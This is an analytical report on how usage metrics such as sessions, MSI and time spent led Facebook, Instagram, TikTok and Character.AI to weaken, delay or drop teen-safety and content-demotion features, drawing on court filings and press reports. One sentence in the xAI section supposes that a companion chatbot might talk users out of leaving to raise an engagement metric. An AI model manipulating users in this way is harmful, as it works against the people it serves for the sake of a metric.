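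On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. More lawsuits were pending, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. Until the deadline, teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and the daily limit fell each week, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The average user spent 70 to 80 minutes a day on the app, so the initial limit affected only heavy users.

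To identify minors, Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside services such as Persona. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company could ask for a face scan or an identity document if these were not enough. Character.AI also offered teenagers new ways to make videos, stories and streams with its characters, partly to keep them on the app.

Character.AI attributed the decision to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and did not cite an experiment. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier safety changes and that he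 expected more teenagers to leave.

According to company records, people had opened more than 21.6 million accounts in the United States by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of them had a declared age under 18. That is about one account in ten, and the true share was probably higher, since children often lie about their age. If those users chatted as much as everyone else, the ban would remove about a tenth of all conversation. No launch rule with engagement as its success metric or as a tight guardrail would allow that, so the company's leaders had to decide on other grounds. They may still have had commercial reasons, because lawsuits and investigations are also expensive.

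### Enforcement of the ban and the company's bankruptcy

The ban was still in place in October 2026, but it covers only open-ended chat. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, objected that under-18s could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up a scene with the app's characters. The original plan also let minors create characters and reread old chats, so JD Supra's *Social Links* called it a "partial ban".

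In a notice to the bankruptcy court, state attorneys general wrote that the ban reaches only users whom the company correctly identifies as under 18, and that people can get around it (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states had been negotiating with the company and had an interest in stressing the ban's weaknesses, but some minors probably do get through, since OpenAI's age-estimation system also mistook some minors for adults.

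The number of minors who still chat is unclear. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) puts the app's audience at roughly 12 million people a month, including at least 2 million children. The figure for children is close to the number of accounts held by self-declared minors in March 2025, before the ban, so it may not describe current use.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It would be easy to conclude that protecting teenagers ruined the company, but its accounts suggest otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's reporting of a sworn declaration by the current chief executive, Colin Adams, gives these figures:

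- The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025.
- Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.
- In August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

Even in its best month, revenue covered only about half of the 2025 computing bill, before salaries and legal fees. Adams also blamed legal costs and investors' fear of litigation, and told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. Nobody has published the ban's net financial effect. It presumably reduced revenue, but it also reduced computing costs, because every conversation costs money to run.

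The sale now puts the ban at risk because, as the attorneys general pointed out, the ban is voluntary and a buyer could reverse it. They asked that any buyer restrict minors' open-ended chats and check ages using more than a self-declared birthdate. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that in November the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set.

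On December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app. The bidder, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, was less than three weeks old. Adams said the new owner was committed to upholding the app's safety standards. A court hearing on the sale is due later in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Unless the court or a regulator makes the ban binding, the new owner could test removing it, and would probably see engagement rise.

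### AI characters at Meta and companions at xAI

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. In January 2026, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, though they could still use its general assistant.

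Like Character.AI with its ban, Meta made the suspension under public and legal pressure and did not present it as the result of an A/B test. New Mexico's attorney general alleged in court that Mark Zuckerberg had earlier rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta responded that the state had selected documents misleadingly. If the allegation is true, the earlier refusal was also an executive's choice, and it is not evidence that a usage metric decided the matter. Meta also had less to lose than Character.AI, since few people join Facebook or Instagram to talk to AI characters, and it described the suspension as temporary.

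Reports suggest that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took an approach similar to Chai's. In July 2025 xAI added companions to its chatbot, Grok, starting with a flirtatious anime character called Ani. The Washington Post reported in February 2026, citing unnamed people, that Musk had championed a metric called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. A companion that talks users out of leaving would score well on this metric, as it could on Chai's measure of conversation length. But Chai published its experiments, whereas the evidence about xAI comes from anonymous accounts. Any claim that the metric led xAI to weaken or reject a particular safety feature is still an inference.

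## Facebook's test of demoting posts rated "bad for the world"

In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of experiments with a model that identified posts users would consider "bad for the world" and made them less visible. They wrote that they had tried a milder version because the first one led people to open the app less often. Facebook approved the milder version. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, described the experiments based on an internal summary of the results.

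### The two experiments

The experiments concerned the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. Software scores each post, largely by predicting how people will respond to it, and puts high-scoring posts near the top. Facebook demotes a post by lowering its score, so the post stays on the site but fewer people see it.

The team asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate a post as bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. The team then used the answers to train a machine-learning model to predict how users would rate other posts, and demoted the ones it predicted they would rate as bad.

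In early tests, the demotions made objectionable posts less visible, as intended. They also reduced the number of times people opened Facebook, a metric called sessions that executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, adding that this had motivated a different approach.

In the next experiment, the team demoted more posts but lowered each one's score by less. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than under the stronger version, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change. The milder version presumably still improved on the existing feed, because it demoted posts that Facebook had previously left alone. Roose and colleagues give no figures for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the team gave up or how many sessions it saved.

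A mild demotion may have the least effect on the most popular posts. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that halving a score pushed most posts far down the feed, but that a few posts had scores as high as a billion. In *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, Bloomberg News described an internal report from October 2019 that found even a 90% cut would barely affect some heavily promoted posts. If the ranking software had multiplied a post's score by 300, a 90% cut would still leave it at 30 times its original score. Widely seen posts were also the ones that users in the survey most often called bad.

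Users' answers are also an imperfect measure of harm. Someone might rate an accurate story bad for the world because it embarrasses a politician they support, so a stronger demotion could have hidden more legitimate posts as well as more harmful ones.

### How repeated redesign weakens a feature

Teams normally revise a feature that fails a test. Bing's team did this with its advertising links, and users benefited because the team had to avoid making the page worse for them. Facebook's team instead had to keep people opening the app, and the easiest way to do that was to demote posts less.

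As an example with invented numbers, suppose demoting posts at full strength cuts views of objectionable posts by 40% and sessions by 0.4%, and both effects shrink in proportion as the team weakens the demotion. Suppose also that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2% fall in sessions.

| Strength of demotion | Cut in views of objectionable posts | True fall in sessions | Chance that the test detects the fall |
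|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40% | 0.4% | Almost 100% |
| Half | 20% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Quarter | 10% | 0.1% | 29% |

If the team tests these versions in order and launches the first one that shows no significant fall, it has a 20% chance of launching the half-strength version and a 57% chance of launching the quarter-strength version. Otherwise it has to weaken the feature further. Nobody has to decide whether an extra 0.3% of sessions is worth showing people many more objectionable posts.

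If the test had four times as many users, the half-strength version would almost certainly fail and the quarter-strength version would fail 80% of the time. A rule that blocks any statistically significant fall in use therefore forces a company to weaken its safety features as it measures use more precisely. A non-inferiority margin, which is a fall the company agrees in advance to tolerate, would avoid this problem. With a margin of 0.3%, the half-strength version would pass a large enough test.

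A redesign can also improve a feature. A more accurate model might remove more objectionable posts for the same loss of sessions, and Facebook's team may have hoped for something similar when it widened the set of posts. But Roose and colleagues mention no minimum level of protection that the new version had to provide. Without one, a team can meet the usage metric by giving up as much protection as necessary.

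Facebook had some reason to take the fall in sessions seriously, since this can be an early sign that a product has got worse. Later feed-ranking experiments have examined whether people come back once they are used to a calmer feed. Lindsay, a technology entrepreneur, argued in *Facebook Has a Recipe For Better Social Media* that the company should risk a short-term loss to train its algorithms on surveys like this one.

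### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook also judged changes to the feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a points total for comments, reshares and other responses to posts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, introduced the idea in January 2018. He said contact with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

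Hagey and Horwitz also found a commercial motive in the internal documents they reviewed for the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In tests in August 2018, the change reduced time spent, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook was therefore willing to accept less time spent when other measures of use held up.

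The 2018 points, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, were:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "Love" or "Angry", or a reshare | 5 |
| Comment, message in a group, or reply to a public event | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare with a photo, video or link | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz describe a slightly different scale, with 30 points for any "significant" comment. They also report that Facebook adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

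An interaction earned the same points whether or not it was pleasant. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of its own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed or came from people arguing with each other about race. At 5 points per share and 15 per comment, the shares and comments add up to 305,000 points before any adjustment, the same as 305,000 likes. A feature that demotes such posts will tend to lower MSI because it prevents arguments that would have added points.

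Facebook reduced this conflict by changing the metric. Its researchers had found that "Angry" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. In 2020 the company cut the weight of an "Angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in September. Demoting a post that attracted these reactions then reduced MSI by less, even if the demotion was just as strong. Angry comments still added points.

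Facebook defended its use of MSI in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 memo to staff. The company wrote that research on wellbeing had heavily influenced the change and that American polarisation had been growing for decades before social media existed. The second point responds to the charge that Facebook caused the country's divisions, but an algorithm could make a feed angrier without being the main cause of polarisation.

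### The April 2020 proposal on reshared posts

Data scientists on Facebook's integrity team, which worked to reduce harmful content, wanted to remove a ranking boost called "downstream MSI". The software gave this boost to posts that it predicted would get comments or shares further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for posts about civic matters and health helped limit false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

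In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of post. In a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition made MSI a guardrail metric, although the memo as reported gives no threshold for a "material" loss, whereas Airbnb and Spotify publish a number for each limit. The condition was hard for this proposal to meet. Facebook's software boosted posts that it predicted would generate MSI, so removing the boost would probably reduce MSI unless the predictions were useless.

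The narrower version probably cost less because civic and health posts made up only part of the feed. Its weakness was that Facebook's software had to recognise those posts. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, employees explained that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. It would compare three measures with a control group:

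- limiting the speed at which posts could spread through reshares
- demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares
- removing the downstream boost from all posts, whatever their subject

The team intended these measures for crises, and had already found that demoting posts after repeated reshares reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. It planned to track misinformation and inflammatory content, along with "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Even in countries where Facebook feared violence, employees had to report how much a protection would reduce use of the platform.

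Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Bloomberg News that the company rarely used demotions based on distance from the original poster because they affect harmless posts as well as misinformation. That is a disadvantage, but the alternative is to rely on classifiers, which miss many harmful posts in languages with less support.

In August 2021, more than a year after the memo, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the company had concluded that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook had delayed a broader fix because of use metrics, but it had not ruled one out permanently.

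Protecting use may not have been the only obstacle. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* describes an April 2020 meeting with Zuckerberg, possibly the same one, about a different proposal. Employees wanted to demote pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views. The employees told Zuckerberg that demoting them would not reduce daily logins or likes, though other researchers thought it might reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI).

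After the meeting, the employees lowered the project's priority "in favor of projects that have a clearer integrity impact". Zuckerberg did approve some of their other ideas, including demoting posts according to each user's own feedback. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that initial results on the copying pages showed no significant impact and that researchers had been free to continue. If so, Facebook was reasonably asking for better evidence that the protection worked. The proposal still shows how hard it is to get a safety feature approved when it must both prove its benefits and avoid a material loss of MSI.

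### The boost for reliable news after the 2020 election

Facebook adopted a stronger measure for a few weeks after the American election of November 2020. False claims of fraud were spreading, and employees proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score Facebook gave publishers based on signs of the quality of their journalism. Zuckerberg agreed, according to three people who spoke to Roose and colleagues. CNN, NPR and the New York Times became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

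Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. They were among the emergency "break glass" measures that Facebook had spent months preparing. Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* reports that Facebook had removed the boost by December.

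Roose and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how a permanent boost would have affected time spent, and there is no public evidence that Facebook ended the boost because use fell. It ended because executives had approved it as a temporary measure. Keeping it would have required a new decision, and its supporters would presumably have had to defend its effect on use.

In the October 2021 memo, Facebook described its emergency measures as "blunt instruments". For example, it had limited live videos that its software identified as possibly about the election, which restricted many unrelated videos too. Facebook said it had withdrawn measures only when conditions became more normal, and had kept some until February 2021. It decided to make permanent an emergency measure that stopped it from recommending civic, political and new groups, but this measure did not change how it ranked news.

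### Facebook's replies and the influence of politics

Osborne told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. Both statements are compatible with the "bad for the world" experiments, which reduced sessions, a different metric from time spent. The team may also have weighed other considerations. But in its own summary, the team described the results as good except for the fall in sessions, and that evidence does not depend on how senior the newspaper's sources were.

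In written answers to senators, Meta (2021), formerly Facebook, addressed concerns that its growth teams might have more influence than its integrity teams. It said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that it placed integrity teams within the groups responsible for its apps. This answer describes how much work the company did on safety, but not which team's metrics took priority in launch reviews. Bloomberg News reported that the integrity team had to explain any potential effect on growth and engagement when it wanted to launch something.

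Politics reportedly stopped some features that might have passed a test of their effect on how much people used Facebook. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed "correct the record", a plan to notify people who had interacted with false news, because the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Facebook also limited a tool for demoting "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments, to groups but not pages. Rosen disputed that politics or reduced use of Facebook had caused either decision. He said the notices had worked less well than hoped and the hate-bait tool could punish publishers for comments left by others.

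Internal documents support the employees' general account. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* quotes an August 2019 post saying that Facebook had dropped a plan to favour high-quality news because of "perceived anti-conservative bias". Facebook had earlier said that it did not withhold feed changes over their effect on any one party. The same documents describe a test of turning off video autoplay. A researcher thought this might be good for users' wellbeing but difficult to introduce widely, because MSI fell immediately and people had fewer long sessions.

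Facebook later made all political content less prominent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations and found that the company had demoted news as well as politics. Demoting both avoids having to judge which publishers are reliable, but it also hides the reliable journalism that Facebook had promoted after the election.

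The company still uses surveys to rank posts. Since 2019 it has asked people whether a post was "worth your time", and Gupta (2021) announced an expansion of such surveys in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers of short videos how well each video matched their interests, partly to encourage people to return more often. A model trained on those answers is likely to increase sessions, whereas the model trained on "bad for the world" ratings reduced them.

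## Teen privacy and screen-time limits at Instagram and TikTok

In 2019 and 2020 Meta considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that only approved followers could see their posts. Staff estimated that the change would prevent millions of unwanted interactions a day but that Instagram would lose teenage users, and Meta postponed the change. TikTok faced a similar choice in late 2022 over limits on teenagers' screen time. It released a limit that teenagers could easily bypass.

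Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from people who are suing the companies. The main source on Instagram is *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page brief that lawyers for American school districts filed in a federal court in California. To get the case to trial, they only had to show that important facts were in dispute, and they had an incentive to pick the most damaging lines from internal documents. They gave an exhibit number for each quotation, but the underlying Meta documents were not public, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The public copy also has names and many figures blacked out, especially in the part about TikTok.

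### Instagram's private-by-default proposal

In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. At the time, strangers could still tag, mention and message people with private accounts. The researcher therefore recommended making all teenagers' accounts private and limiting tags, mentions and group messages to people the teenager was connected to.

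Meta asked its growth team, which works to increase the number of users, how making teenagers' accounts private by default would affect Instagram. One reply was that it would "likely smash engagement". In March 2020 researchers set out two options. Instagram could make all new teenagers' accounts private, or it could invite teenagers to choose a private account. The researchers noted that the second option would put engagement metrics at less risk. In April Meta told its wellbeing researchers that it would not create any new default settings.

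The researchers then published an internal note supporting that decision, arguing that stricter defaults would stop new users from forming good relationships with people they didn't already know. That would be a real loss for some teenagers, who go online to find others who share their interests. But the school districts quote messages in which the same researchers privately called the outcome close to the "worst-case scenario", and say that leaders had already made the choice when they asked for a justification.

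Meta's leaders considered the idea again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended "Launch Now". Only the growth team recommended "Don't Launch (Now)". Meta did not launch the setting that year because, according to an internal document, "the growth impact was too high".

### Where the estimates came from

The districts rely on three numbers, and they do not explain how Meta's staff calculated any of them:

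- **A loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year.** The growth team had made this estimate by spring 2020. The districts cite a witness's testimony about it.
- **A loss of 2.2% of teenagers who use Instagram each day.** This is the growth team's estimate from August 2020, and the launch document describes it as the effect after five years.
- **A reduction of 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.** This comes from an internal slide and from testimony, and it covers direct messages only.

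The 2.2% figure is a forecast, because nobody can observe a five-year effect in an A/B test. The growth team was asked to consider "friending losses" as well as lower engagement. The team presumably reasoned that teenagers with private accounts would make fewer connections and so have less reason to come back. This is plausible, but such a forecast is much less certain than an experimental result.

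The estimate of the benefit is also uncertain. The districts do not define "unwanted", which could cover anything from spam to a sexual approach. They multiply 5.4 million by 365 to argue that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". The original figure, as they quote it, is not limited to messages from adults. The calculation also assumes that the setting would have protected every teenager from the first day. If Instagram had applied it only to new accounts, the benefit would have grown slowly.

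If the estimates are right, Instagram would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each monthly teenage user it lost. Even if the true number were about 130, many people would think the trade-off worthwhile.

In September 2020, five months after the April decision, employees found that inappropriate interactions between adults and minors were 38 times as common in Instagram's direct messages as on Facebook Messenger.

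### The partial default of 2021

Instagram introduced the protections in stages. In March 2021, Meta's *Continuing to Make Instagram Safer for the Youngest Members of Our Community* (2021) announced that Instagram would stop adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them. In July, Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) announced private accounts by default for new users who said they were under 16. The districts treat the two steps as a single launch in March, but Instagram's own timeline dates the private default to July.

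Instagram's 2021 privacy change did not apply to existing accounts or to new users aged 16 or 17. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified that the original plan had covered all users. She also said the 2021 version was not a true default. New users saw a screen asking them to choose between a public and a private account, with "private" already selected. According to the school districts' brief, Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because it was concerned about growth. Facebook's demotion of posts rated "bad for the world" also launched in a weaker form than first proposed.

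One employee wrote that the change had badly hurt teenagers' engagement and retention, with "no detectable benefit" on Meta's measures of harmful content and behaviour. The districts quote this to show that Meta acted to please regulators, but it also weakens their claim that a private default would have prevented millions of unwanted interactions a day. The weaker version may have protected few people, or Meta's metrics may not have captured the benefit.

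The restriction on messages also had gaps. In February 2022, staff found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The software did not block senders whose age it couldn't predict, and it let through some who gave no age.

### Teen Accounts

Meta launched Teen Accounts on September 17, 2024, extending private accounts to all teenagers on Instagram. Anyone under 18 who signed up in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia got a private account, and Meta planned to move existing teenage users within 60 days, according to Fortune's *Instagram makes teen accounts private by default* (2024). Meta planned to extend the change to the European Union later that year. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta still lists private accounts among its default settings for teenagers.

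Axios' *Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes* (2024) reported that the changes affected over 100 million accounts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Axios that the changes were a business decision and that earning more trust from parents would be in the company's interest "over the long run." The districts attribute the changes to five years of public pressure and litigation. These explanations could both be right, because criticism gives a company more reason to want parents' trust. Such trust takes years to build, so it would hardly have shown up in the metrics the growth team used in 2020.

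Teen Accounts protect only users Meta can identify as teenagers. According to estimates in internal documents quoted by the districts, at least 30% to 40% of teenagers were registered as adults. Meta acknowledged that teenagers may lie about their age and said it would ask for proof more often.

### The test of hiding like counts

Instagram also ran a test called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on people's posts. Its researchers considered like counts a major cause of negative social comparison, in which people feel worse about themselves after looking at others' posts. TikTok's staff similarly wrote, in a document quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General (2024), that the app's emphasis on likes and comments could leave people who don't get them "self-conscious, jealous, and bitter".

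In 2019, Instagram head Adam Mosseri announced a test of hiding like counts in the United States. Instagram's researchers found that hiding the counts made users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves, and that both teenagers and adults compared likes less often. Hiding them also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. After further tests in early 2020, Meta dropped the plan to hide likes for everyone. In 2021 it released the feature as an option that users had to find in their settings.

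In the hypothetical break-reminder example, the company could measure the drop in use but not the benefit. Instagram's researchers did detect a benefit, but it wasn't enough. A larger test would not have settled the question, because Meta also had to decide how much revenue and use it would give up to make people feel better.

Meta had some grounds for caution. The districts do not report how large the benefit was, and even a small effect can be statistically significant in a test with millions of people. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice" about not counting likes but that he was not convinced a full release would be positive. According to another document, Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had presented to him in February 2020.

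One employee wrote that the bar for improvements in wellbeing "has been set too high to be achievable", and another doubted that Instagram could ever ship a broad wellbeing change if it couldn't ship this one. Meta could have avoided much of this argument by stating before the test how large a benefit it needed and how much revenue it was willing to lose.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

According to the school districts' brief, TikTok's government relations team pushed in late 2022 for the quick release of a screen-time feature because American and European politicians were criticising the company over addiction. The trust and safety team proposed a hard cap on teenagers' use. Government relations preferred a default limit that teenagers could turn off, and TikTok released something close to that in 2023. After 60 minutes in a day, the app asked teenagers for a four-digit code, which let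 them keep watching.

In TikTok's experiment with the prompt, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. According to the Kentucky complaint, quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), TikTok had three "success metrics" for the tool. The first was to improve "public trust in the TikTok platform" through media coverage, and none was to reduce teenagers' screen time. Boise State Public Radio (2024) reported that a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent".

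TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The districts also describe a cap on how far screen-time tools could reduce use by minors and the heaviest users, but the number is blacked out, so it's unclear whether this is the same limit.

TikTok in effect treated time spent as a guardrail metric that could fall by up to 10%, a generous margin compared with the losses Meta refused to accept. But TikTok set no minimum reduction, so the prompt could pass even if it barely reduced screen time. Kentucky's lawyers complained that screen time fell far less than the company had expected and that it did not try to make the tool more effective.

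Even a modest response from teenagers would have led TikTok to reconsider the design. By a rough calculation, if all of them had stopped at 60 minutes, average use would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes. If a representative quarter had stopped there and the rest had ignored the prompt, the average would have fallen by at least 12 minutes, or 11%, which was enough to trigger a review. The actual drop was 1.5 minutes, equivalent to about 3% of teenagers stopping at 60 minutes.

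TikTok could argue that the prompt was meant to help teenagers make their own decisions. An internal document described the focus of Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, as addiction and TikTok's as "agency". From 2021, Douyin limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and locked them out overnight. A hard cap might also lead teenagers to lie about their age or switch to another app. However, half of the teenagers in TikTok's own focus groups wanted tools that would stop them from ignoring a limit. TikTok also measured the prompt's success by media coverage, which doesn't show whether teenagers were making their own decisions.

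TikTok reportedly applied similar limits to other protections. It planned to make its recommendations less repetitive because some users were seeing video after video about depression or dieting, but it capped the acceptable loss of time spent on the app at another redacted figure. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges that employees also "pushed hard" to make a face-retouching tool slightly less prominent for users under 16, and that TikTok refused for an extended period because the change would have hurt "key growth metrics".

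### Why ineffective features pass most easily

A company that releases only the safety features that barely reduce use will tend to select ones that barely change what people do. This is almost unavoidable for screen-time tools, which work by reducing use. If a company tests ten of them and rejects every one that lowers time spent, it will be left with tools that don't reduce use, though it can still truthfully say that it offers teenagers many ways to manage their time.

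The team behind Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which suggests stopping after 20 minutes, planned to disregard any version that caused a material loss in growth, engagement or revenue. The team could not test a version that was on by default for new teenage users. Leaders considered that version a "one-way door" because withdrawing a safety feature after launch would look bad. Meta released the reminder as an option after finding that this version would not affect time spent or revenue.

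It had no effect because hardly anyone would use it. Only 0.45% turned it on, so even if it had halved those people's time on Instagram, total time spent would have fallen by about 0.2%. Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That may well be true, but it describes only the few who had chosen them. The districts report similarly low use of other optional tools:

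| Optional Instagram tool | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Hiding like counts | 3.48% of young users |
| Take a Break | 0.45% |
| Parental supervision | 0.38% of young users |
| Quiet Mode, which limits notifications | 0.26% of users |
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |

Low uptake does not prove that people would dislike a tool if it were on by default. Many people never look at their settings, and Meta's own research showed that its tools were hard to find. Some people have good reasons to leave a tool off, and making it optional respects that choice. A company could learn more by turning the feature on for a random group and counting how many people turn it off. The "one-way door" rule prevented Meta from running that test with teenagers.

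The selection effect is weaker for features that protect people without reducing use. For example, a better filter for abusive messages might make Instagram both safer and more pleasant. Private accounts and hidden likes are an intermediate case. They are not designed to reduce use, but they may do so because contact with strangers and interest in likes both bring people back to the app.

Meta also limited how much a change to its ranking software could worsen its safety measure, to 0.1% for users in general and 0.24% for teenagers. The reason for the difference may be statistical, because measurements are noisier in smaller groups, and a group about a sixth the size of another has roughly 2.4 times the uncertainty. But the looser limit still allows changes that are worse for teenagers. Meta could have kept the same limit for both groups and run longer tests for teenagers. An expert witness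 for Meta conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" that the rule protected teenagers less than it should.

### The companies' replies

Meta rejects the districts' account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the allegations "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and the television station KOAA quoted the company as calling them an attempt to present "a deliberately misleading picture". Meta said the full record would show that for over a decade it had listened to parents, researched the issues that matter most and made real changes to protect teenagers, such as Teen Accounts and expanded parental controls. Stone also said the lawsuit misrepresented Meta's work on safety features, which he called "broadly effective". The company had asked the court to strike the documents, but Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

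Meta had responded in much the same way to a 2023 lawsuit by American states. JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023) quotes a statement in which Meta said it wanted teenagers to have safe, age-appropriate experiences online. Meta said it had over 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents, and had spent a decade working on these issues and hiring people who had dedicated their careers to them. It accused the states of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

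TikTok's documents became public by accident because readers could recover the confidential passages Kentucky's lawyers had blacked out in their complaint by pasting them into another file, according to MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction*. A judge later ordered the material removed from the public record. TikTok called it "highly irresponsible" of NPR to publish information under a court seal. It said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and took outdated documents out of context to misrepresent its commitment to safety, as quoted in Newser's *TikTok Docs Show Fast Addiction, Stripping Teens*. Spokesman Alex Haurek said TikTok was proud of its work to protect teenagers and would keep improving the product. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Accused by States of Features Addicting, Harming Kids* reports that he listed default screen-time limits, parental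 tools and private accounts for under-16s among its safeguards.

The charge of cherry-picking is most convincing for the chat messages, in which employees exaggerate, joke and complain about decisions they did not make. It is less convincing for the August 2020 launch document, which records each team's recommendation, and for former employees' testimony under oath. The full documents could still change how this evidence should be read, for instance by showing that the forecasts of lost users were careful or that leaders doubted the 5.4 million figure. Neither company offered different numbers in these statements.

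### The 2026 trials

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

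The verdict supports the general claim that Meta neglected young users' wellbeing. But it concerned harm to one person, and did not establish whether Meta should have made accounts private in 2020 or whether Meta's estimates were right. The verdict was against Meta and Google, so it did not address TikTok's prompt.

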